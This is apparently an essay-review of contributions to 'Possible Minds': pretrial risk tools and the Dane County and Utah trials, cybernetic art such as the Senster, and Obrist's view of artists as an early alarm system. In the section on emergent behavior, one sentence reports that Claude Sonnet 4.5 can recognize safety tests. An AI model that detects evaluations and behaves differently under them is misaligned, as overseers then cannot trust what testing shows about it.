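The history of atlases undermines the idea that science consists of following rules, but it does not show whether a formula predicts crime better than a judge. A judge could accept all of that history and still predict worse than a tally of nine factors. The two literatures also concern different tasks. Reading a brain-wave recording means classifying a picture, while Grove and Meehl's formulas combine such readings after someone has made them.

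Bail judges also lack some of the feedback that helped the atlas readers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research showing that people learn from hearing the correct answer after each case. A teacher can give a student of brain waves the answer, but if a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay, the judge never finds out what he would have done outside.

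The best evidence on Milgram's plan comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the court commissioner at the first hearing received the PSA. The commissioner then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The Associated Press (2019) reported one hearing for a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone as she called 911. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA in ordering a signature bond.

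The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance easily explains. The PSA also made no significant difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

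The researchers' two tentative explanations are that the scores only weakly separated high-risk from low-risk people and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave well under bail but not without it. Before these findings were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

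It is harder to establish whether the decisions became more accurate, since nobody can observe how a jailed person would have behaved outside. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomization to address this problem. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows the true number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves of the trial. If officials without the PSA release 500 of those 700, and officials with it release 520, unnecessary bail falls from 200 cases to 180. The drop would still be 20 if the true number were 600 or 800.

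They applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found no significant change in accuracy. Automatically following the recommendations of either the PSA or Llama 3, a language model that they gave the same facts, would have imposed more unnecessary bail, particularly on non-white defendants. They then varied the weight of an unnecessary bail order relative to a release that ends in a new crime. The data favored the human official when this weight was at least 1.78, and never favored the PSA alone. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, according to the longer preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

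Galison could cite these results, but they do not overturn Grove and Meehl. The recommendations depended on the county's cutoffs as well as the scores, so they may have been harsh more because of local policy than because of bad prediction. Llama 3 is also far weaker than the models of 2026. The estimates depend on how officials react to a score, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to study how such reactions could bias the Dane County results.

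A sister trial in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing, found the opposite pattern, with judges harsher than the tool. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 cases. In 52.7 percent of the cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent of those with it, judges imposed cash bail although the tool favored release. Whether this was an improvement depends on one's values, because the decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

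Imai and colleagues also note that all risk scores are limited because they estimate what a person will do if released, not what bail would change. Two defendants who each have a 30 percent risk of rearrest would get the same score, even if bail would cut that risk to 10 percent for one and make no difference to the other.

Results elsewhere are mixed. A study of more than 60,000 cases in North Carolina found more releases and no increase in new crime, according to Arnold Ventures' summary, *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development, and the county changed other policies at the same time. *Effects of Pretrial Risk Assessments on Release Decisions and Misconduct Outcomes* associates such tools with slightly more rearrests. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that judges in New York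 City do not follow the recommendations and that their departures vary by race.

Using a risk tool thus tends to release more people where judges are stricter than its recommendations and to detain more where judges are more lenient. Choosing between those results requires weighing unnecessary jail against crime, and a prediction is not enough to settle that. The trials therefore support Galison's second lesson, about competing virtues, more than they support a general trust in judges.

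### Neural networks that learn from experts

Trained judgment seemed to need people because nobody could write down the rules. Neural networks have removed that obstacle. In 2023 researchers reported in *JAMA Neurology* that a network trained on some 30,000 expert-labeled brain-wave recordings read routine recordings as accurately as specialists. Galison's own example was the classification of galaxies. Astronomers had too many images to classify, so they recruited the public through a website called Galaxy Zoo, and later trained networks to do it. Galison said the astronomers had gained "opacity and capacity at the same time". The networks gave the right answers where experts could check them, but nobody could tell how they reached them.

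These networks show that such sorting does not require a human being. They do not vindicate the algorists of the 1990s, whose formulas anyone could read. By Galison's own definition, such a network has trained judgment, because it learned from experts' examples, can repeat what it learned, and cannot be reduced to explicit rules. Once trained, it also works without human intervention, a requirement of mechanical objectivity. Galison's second and third stages therefore look less like opposites than they did in 1950.

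To show that a network trained on experts' labels identifies seizures better than those experts, researchers need independent evidence, for instance from surgery. The problem is worse in courts, where a network trained on judges' decisions would copy the judges, and one trained on arrests would copy the habits of the police.

Algorithms remain opaque, but Galison's listeners questioned whether opacity is unique to machines. Hillis was surprised that Galison considered people any easier to inspect, since they often make up reasons for their decisions afterward. Galison conceded this, but thought that one can sometimes learn more by asking a person. Gershenfeld noted that engineers can force networks to compress their data into a few features, which people can sometimes interpret.

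Hillis is right about minds, but a court does not depend on judges knowing how their own minds work. It requires them to state reasons that a lawyer can attack and a higher court can reject. Legislators could demand something similar of software, as Idaho's law begins to do.

### An earlier article on Wiener and prediction

Galison had written about the prediction of human behavior long before this essay, in "The Ontology of the Enemy" (*Critical Inquiry*, 1994). He traces cybernetics to Wiener's wartime work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be, while the pilot tries to dodge. Wiener treated the pilot and plane as a single feedback system and estimated its next movements statistically from its previous ones. The device never entered service, but Galison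 argues that Wiener extended this picture of the enemy to the gunner and eventually to human beings in general. The article is persuasive about where Wiener found his model, but the military origin did not determine how cybernetics was later used, since anthropologists and artists soon adopted it for their own purposes.

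## Caroline A. Jones and Hans Ulrich Obrist on what artists know about AI

In "The Artistic Use of Cybernetic Beings", Jones argues that artists who worked with Wiener's ideas in the 1950s and 1960s used cybernetics to give objects behavior and had little interest in machines that think. At first, few of them had access to a computer. They used copper wire, switches and sensors to build sculptures that flinched, swayed or came closer when somebody entered the room. Jones thinks AI researchers have forgotten this work and could learn from it.

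### A shy robot in a company museum

Her best example is the Senster, which the Polish-born sculptor Edward Ihnatowicz made for the electronics company Philips. It stood from 1970 to 1974 in the Evoluon, the company's science museum in Eindhoven. Digital Canon's *The Senster* describes a steel skeleton four meters tall with two fixed legs and a long neck moved by hydraulics.

Four microphones in the Senster's head located sounds, and two radar units measured movement. A radar wave that bounces off a moving object returns at a slightly different frequency. The difference is 2vf/c, where v is the object's speed toward the radar, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. The radar worked at 10 gigahertz, so a hand approaching at one meter per second shifted the echo by about 67 hertz. A 16-bit computer (Jones says 12-bit) turned the readings into a few responses. A gentle sound drew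 the head toward the visitor, and a loud one made it pull back. Jones says fast movements also made the machine recoil, while Digital Canon says the head followed them.

The machine's shyness matters most to Jones, because visitors had to lower their voices and slow their gestures before it would approach. In *Senster*, Jones (2021) compares it to the Golem and Frankenstein stories in reverse, with a huge, eyeless creature that listens patiently. She also recounts that when Ihnatowicz first tested the program, he cleared his throat and its head turned toward him.

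Digital Canon gives a more practical reason for the shyness. The original program reacted to loud sounds, which led visiting school groups to make a lot of noise, so Philips asked for a version that preferred quiet. But Ihnatowicz had already built a smaller sculpture called SAM, which turned toward people as they talked. Monoskop's *Edward Ihnatowicz* notes that SAM responded more to quiet, sustained sound than to shouting, so he probably had the idea before Philips made its request.

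SAM was in "Cybernetic Serendipity", an exhibition that Jasia Reichardt curated at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts in 1968. *Exhibitionary Feedback. On Cybernetic Serendipity* counts 43 composers, artists and poets, and 87 engineers, doctors and other specialists. Reichardt mixed their work so that visitors could not tell who had made what. The catalog's cover showed Robot K-456, a comically dysfunctional robot by Nam June Paik.

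The cybernetician Gordon Pask hung five "male" and "female" mobiles from the ceiling. Each male had two drives that built up over time, and it displayed them as orange and puce light. To satisfy a drive, it signaled with a flashing light, and a receptive female answered with a sound in time with the flashes. Pask hoped visitors would learn to signal too.

In New York that year, Wen-Ying Tsai showed steel rods on a plate that vibrated 30 times a second under a strobe light. At 30 flashes a second, the rods would appear frozen. At 29, they would seem to sway once a second, because each flash would catch them slightly later in their swing. When visitors clapped, the flash rate changed and the rods seemed to respond, though their vibration did not change.

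Jones likes these works but finds them uncritical and largely masculine, and she calls Pask's mating game "reactionary gender theater". As a corrective, she turns to the women artists of the 1990s, above all Lynn Hershman Leeson, whose *Tillie, the Telerobotic Doll* had cameras for eyes. People on the internet could turn the doll's head and watch the gallery visitors who were looking at it.

### Three cells and some fireflies

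Jones then turns to a 2014 work by the French artist Philippe Parreno that runs on the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's set of rules for cells on a grid. Gardner (1970) gives the rules in *The Game of Life, Part I*. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and dies otherwise. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three neighbors are alive. All the changes happen at once.

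The pattern Conway called a blinker starts as three live cells in a horizontal row. The two end cells have one live neighbor each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The empty cells directly above and below the middle touch all three live cells, so both come alive. Every other empty cell touches at most two and stays empty. The row is now vertical, and the next step makes it horizontal again.

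In the pre-publication text of her essay, Jones writes that cells die of crowding when they have three live neighbors, but the number should be four. The error doesn't affect the blinker, but under her rule a two-by-two block, which lasts forever in Conway's game, would vanish at once.

Parreno's automaton uses rules of this kind to decide how long each animated sequence of firefly drawings lasts. Vega Foundation's *With a Rhythmic Instinction to be Able to Travel Beyond Existing Forces* explains that a sequence may last for minutes or at most a day. When it ends, one drawing freezes and the system restarts. Jones contrasts the piece with a Stephen Hawking documentary whose narrator says that Conway's patterns can reproduce "just as life does in the real world". She replies that a model becomes intelligent only when living creatures engage with it and give it meaning.

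Jones does not mention that the fireflies come from a 1975 essay by Pier Paolo Pasolini, who used their disappearance to write about fascism's survival in industrial Italy. Parreno's subject is therefore more political than her reading suggests.

### Left and right cybernetics

Jones divides cybernetics into two traditions. Right cybernetics led to automated weapons, Uber's treatment of its drivers and Google's ambitions. Left cybernetics is the tradition of artists, theoretical biologists and anthropologists, and its name is partly a pun on what history "left" behind. She admits the term is inadequate.

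Jones relies mainly on Gregory Bateson, who held that a mind extends along every pathway that carries information, including those outside the skin. His example was a man felling a tree. Each stroke depends on the cut from the last, so the loop that guides the work runs through eyes, brain, arms, axe and tree. Bateson thought it arbitrary to call only the part inside the head a mind. He also said that corporations bring together only "parts of persons", whose decisions lose contact with the wider mind.

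In her talk at the Morris gathering, *Questioning the Cranial Paradigm*, Jones (2019) offered the immune system as a second model. It learns and remembers without a brain to direct it. It tolerates foreign proteins that arrive as food, though the same proteins in the lungs might cause a violent asthma attack. She said that the system has goals but that they "shift every day". The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that its goal of protecting the host is stable and only its methods change.

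Jones granted that this sounded reasonable, then asked why evolution had not eliminated cancer. Axelrod was right, because a system can make a mistake only if it has a goal, and Jones had just agreed with the novelist Ian McEwan that the immune system makes mistakes, as when it attacks the body's own tissue. She was also too hopeful about treating autoimmune diseases by feeding patients the protein their immune system attacks. The treatment worked in mice, but a large trial in people with multiple sclerosis failed in 1997.

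Jones's labels are neater than the historical record. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows Stewart Brand, who read Wiener among artists and published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for people starting communes. Brand later cofounded a consulting firm that advised large corporations. His book *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974) contains both a conversation with Bateson and a report on computer hackers, some of them at Stanford's military-funded AI laboratory. Brand also endorsed *Possible Minds* in a blurb that Brockman reprints on Edge.

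The same mixture appears within single careers. Emerson (2025), in *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, notes that Ashby sought "a logic of pure mechanism" for building an artificial brain. Ashby had also written that the brain is "an acting machine", not a thinking one, a phrase that could sum up Jones's essay. Neural networks have mixed origins too. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I*, argues that their midcentury designers deliberately made room for intuition and emotion.

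The Senster itself was a company's showpiece. According to Monoskop, its program strongly resembles the behavior-based robotics of a decade later, in which a robot acts mostly through simple reactions to its sensors, without a central model of the world to plan each move. Rodney Brooks, another *Possible Minds* author, developed that approach at MIT, where he later directed the AI laboratory. He also cofounded iRobot, which sold vacuum cleaners to households and bomb-disposal robots to the US Army. Engineers thus arrived at something similar to Ihnatowicz's kind of machine, rather than simply leaving it behind, and sold it to both of Jones's camps. Her labels describe people's purposes for a machine better than they describe separate traditions of research.

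### Whether emergent behavior still eludes AI

In the table of contents, Brockman prints Jones's claim that cybernetic artists deal with "the emergent behaviors of life that elude AI in its current condition". Emergent behavior usually means behavior that arises from simple parts or rules without anyone having specified it. In that sense, the claim was outdated about seven months after the book came out. In September 2019, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek and were rewarded for staying hidden or for finding the others. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Many more cases have since appeared in language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize safety tests.

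Jones could answer that she meant the behavior of living things, which eat, grow and die. Language models still can't do these things, but neither can Tsai's rods or Parreno's fireflies, so this answer gives artists no advantage over engineers. Her stronger point is that thinking happens partly in the body and its surroundings, and a chatbot's success at conversation does not refute that.

Some artists now use living matter and AI together. *Pierre Huyghe's Art, Bio-Machines, and the Question of Life* (Maurer, 2025) describes installations that combine algae, cells and insects with sensors and generative AI. Parreno has used bacteria linked to AI to switch the lights and raise the blinds in a Berlin gallery. These works fit the culture of symbiosis between species that Jones calls for in *A Common Sense*, but they do not maintain her opposition between AI and cybernetic art.

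### Obrist's alarm system

Jones looks to past artists for alternatives that were not pursued, while Obrist wants artists to look ahead. His essay "Making the Invisible Visible" began as a 2018 lecture, and Goethe-Institut's *Making the invisible visible* reprints it. He takes his thesis from Marshall McLuhan, who called art "an early alarm system" that anticipates new technology and trains people's perception so that they can cope with it. *Exploring the relation between AI and art*, a shorter version of the essay, applies the phrase to today's artists.

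The claim is easy to confirm with hindsight. In 1982 Paik had a car knock down Robot K-456 outside the Whitney Museum in New York and called it the first accident of the twenty-first century. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, his joke looks prophetic. But nobody keeps a list of artworks whose predictions failed. A fairer test is to check how the warnings of the artists Obrist chose in 2018 turned out.

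The German artist and filmmaker Hito Steyerl gave Obrist the phrase "artificial stupidity". She meant programs such as the bots that spread political messages on Twitter. She described them as "two or maybe three lines of script" and said they had monumental effects on global politics. There were many bots, but evidence of their effect is weak. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimated that they might have added 1.8 percentage points to the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum and 3.2 points to Donald Trump's vote in 2016. To reach those figures, they had to assume that whatever shifts opinion on Twitter also shifts votes.

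In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues used better data on individuals, comparing what American Twitter users had seen from Russian influence accounts in 2016 with the same users' survey answers. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and they found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. People ran many of those accounts by hand, so the study is only indirect evidence about bots.

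Obrist asked how powerful far more advanced techniques would be. Hause Lin and colleagues partly answered this with an experiment before the 2024 US election. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Political advertising usually has a smaller effect, although the participants in this experiment had agreed to talk to the chatbot. Steyerl was right to worry about automated persuasion, but the best evidence for it comes from chatbots that argue well.

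### Pictures of what a network sees

Steyerl's other warning, which has held up better, concerns images such as those made by DeepDream, a Google program from 2015. DeepDream feeds a picture to a network trained to recognize objects, alters the pixels to strengthen whatever the network has faintly detected, and repeats the process many times. Dogs appear in clouds because the training pictures included more than a hundred breeds of dog. Mike Tyka, an engineer who worked on such images, told Steyerl that they came from a need to know what was happening in the black box.

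Steyerl objected that people treat the results almost as documentary photographs, whereas art historians have learned to distinguish many kinds of abstraction. DeepDream supports her objection, because whoever runs it chooses the starting picture, the layer of the network and the amount of smoothing, and different choices give very different images of the same network. Such pictures can still be useful as evidence, because interpretability researchers can test what they suggest by changing the network and watching what happens. Examining the pictures with a trained eye can't replace that test.

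Trevor Paglen made a similar point in his 2017 performance *Sight Machine*. He filmed the Kronos Quartet as it played, ran the video through software for face detection, object recognition and missile guidance, and projected the results above the musicians. Obrist concludes that algorithms always reflect their makers' values and interests. The performance illustrates his claim well but is weak evidence for it, because a viewer cannot tell a biased label from an ordinary error.

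For his next project, in 2019, Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford let people upload selfies to see how a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, would classify them. Some of the labels were racist insults. Within days, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove some 600,000 pictures of people, though they had already begun reviewing the labels. The artwork did serve as an alarm, but researchers had also raised one. In 2018 the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. She first noticed the problem while building an art project.

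### Rachel Rose and the image generators

The video artist Rachel Rose told Obrist that she did not expect machines to replace artists. To explain, she used a story from the director Peter Brook, who spent a month designing a set for *The Tempest*. He began with a Japanese garden, tried a white box, a black box and a realistic set, and then returned to the garden. He made each choice in reaction to the one before. Rose thought such choices rest on a "core feeling" that involves empathy and mortality. She did not imagine machine learning making an image or writing a poem independently, but expected it to fill gaps in an artist's labor, much as Photoshop's tools do.

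Her prediction about tools came true almost literally when Adobe added an image generator to Photoshop in 2023. Her view of decisions also has some support. In 2022, Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in the image generator Midjourney. He said he had revised his instructions at least 624 times. Like Brook, he was reacting to each result, though the machine did the drawing.

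Audiences may not be able to detect the core feeling. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers could not tell a chatbot's poems from those of famous poets, and rated the chatbot's more highly. This means that a work can move people without the feeling that Rose considers essential. It does not show that the chatbot felt anything. Buyers of illustrations pay for the finished image, and many illustrators made their living by filling the gaps in labor that Rose wanted software to fill. Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that postings for image-making jobs on a large freelancing platform fell by 17 percent, relative to those for manual work, after image generators appeared.

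The engineer in that conversation, whom Obrist calls Kenric McDowell, warned of a "demonic mirror" in which people want a computer to write their novels. The Long Now Foundation's *Neural Media* recounts that McDowell, now K Allado-McDowell, founded Google's Artists + Machine Intelligence program after seeing a hallucinatory squirrel that a neural network had generated. In 2020 Allado-McDowell wrote *Pharmako-AI* by taking turns with the language model GPT-3. The book is a collaboration, as McDowell had recommended to Obrist, but it comes much closer than Photoshop does to having a computer write people's books.

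### Simulated worlds and a séance

Obrist treats Ian Cheng as an exception among artists who mostly comment on AI, because Cheng builds with it. In the *Emissaries* trilogy (2015–2017), animals and other creatures follow their own rules in a ruined landscape, and their interactions produce a story that never repeats. Cheng told the programmer Richard Evans that characters with a better grasp of social situations would let an artist change one detail and get "something quite artistic and beautiful".

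Joon Sung Park and colleagues built something very similar in 2023. They put 25 characters, each run by a language model, in a simulated town and gave one the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it, and five came. Cheng had recognized what his medium lacked, which is more modest than sounding the alarm McLuhan described but easier to verify.

Suzanne Treister turned to the history of cybernetics in *Hexen 2.0* (2009–2011). She made thirty works about the participants in the Macy conferences, designed a tarot deck, and made a video showing the participants as guests at a séance. She drew attention to those who had worked for the military. Obrist is surprised that no visual artist took part in the conferences, given von Foerster's love of art. Treister's work also fits awkwardly with Jones's division between left and right cyberneticians, because it seats both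 groups at the same table.

### What the alarm missed

Obrist's essay does not mention where training pictures come from, who labels them or how much electricity the machines use. By 2023 artists were suing the makers of image generators for training on their work without permission. Obrist also described AI as a technology in its infancy, with much greater capabilities still to come. Few people in 2018 expected these capabilities to arrive so soon, but if art is an early alarm system, it should anticipate such changes better than most people do.

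Artists have since taken up these subjects. In *3 Questions for Hito Steyerl*, an interview for the Frankfurt gallery Schirn, Somaini (2026) asked Steyerl about her film *Mechanical Kurds* (2025). The film records people in the Kurdish region of northern Iraq who labeled images for AI companies until machines could write the captions themselves. Steyerl says the machine vision they helped develop went into drones that were shooting at people in the same region. She does not trace particular labels to particular drones, which would be very hard for anyone outside the companies. She is also studying plans for a $50 billion data center in Topusko, a depopulated Croatian town, and suspects the project may be a scheme to inflate its value for investors.

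Steyerl and a colleague are building an image generator, Lossy, from public-domain and openly licensed pictures. She says simple design choices cut the energy for training by up to 75 percent and the energy for making images by two thirds. As of June 2026 they had built prototypes but had not trained the full-size model, so it is not yet known whether the savings will carry over to it.

The Serpentine now has five curators for technology. Digital Watch's *What Happens When Humans and Robots Create Art Together?* (2025) describes Obrist presenting two of its projects at Davos. For *The Call*, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded choirs, trained a model on the voices, and worked out rules for governing the data. This addresses consent, which Obrist's essay passed over. Alexandra Daisy Ginsberg's *Pollinator Pathmaker* uses an algorithm to design gardens that support as many pollinators as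 possible. Obrist's guest, Sougwen Chung, paints with a robot that moves only when a headset detects brainwaves associated with creative flow. Chung learns how to reach that state by watching the robot start and stop, which makes the work a feedback loop in Wiener's sense.

Obrist also told the Davos audience that every company and government should have an artist in residence and an artist on its board. The idea comes from the Artist Placement Group, which Barbara Steveni and John Latham founded in London in the 1960s. The engineer Billy Klüver and the artist Robert Rauschenberg were pairing artists with engineers in New York at about the same time. An artist inside an AI company might see training data and product plans that Steyerl has to guess at. But the company would also employ or fund the artist, as Philips funded the Senster. Philips asked for a quieter version and dismantled the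 sculpture after four years.
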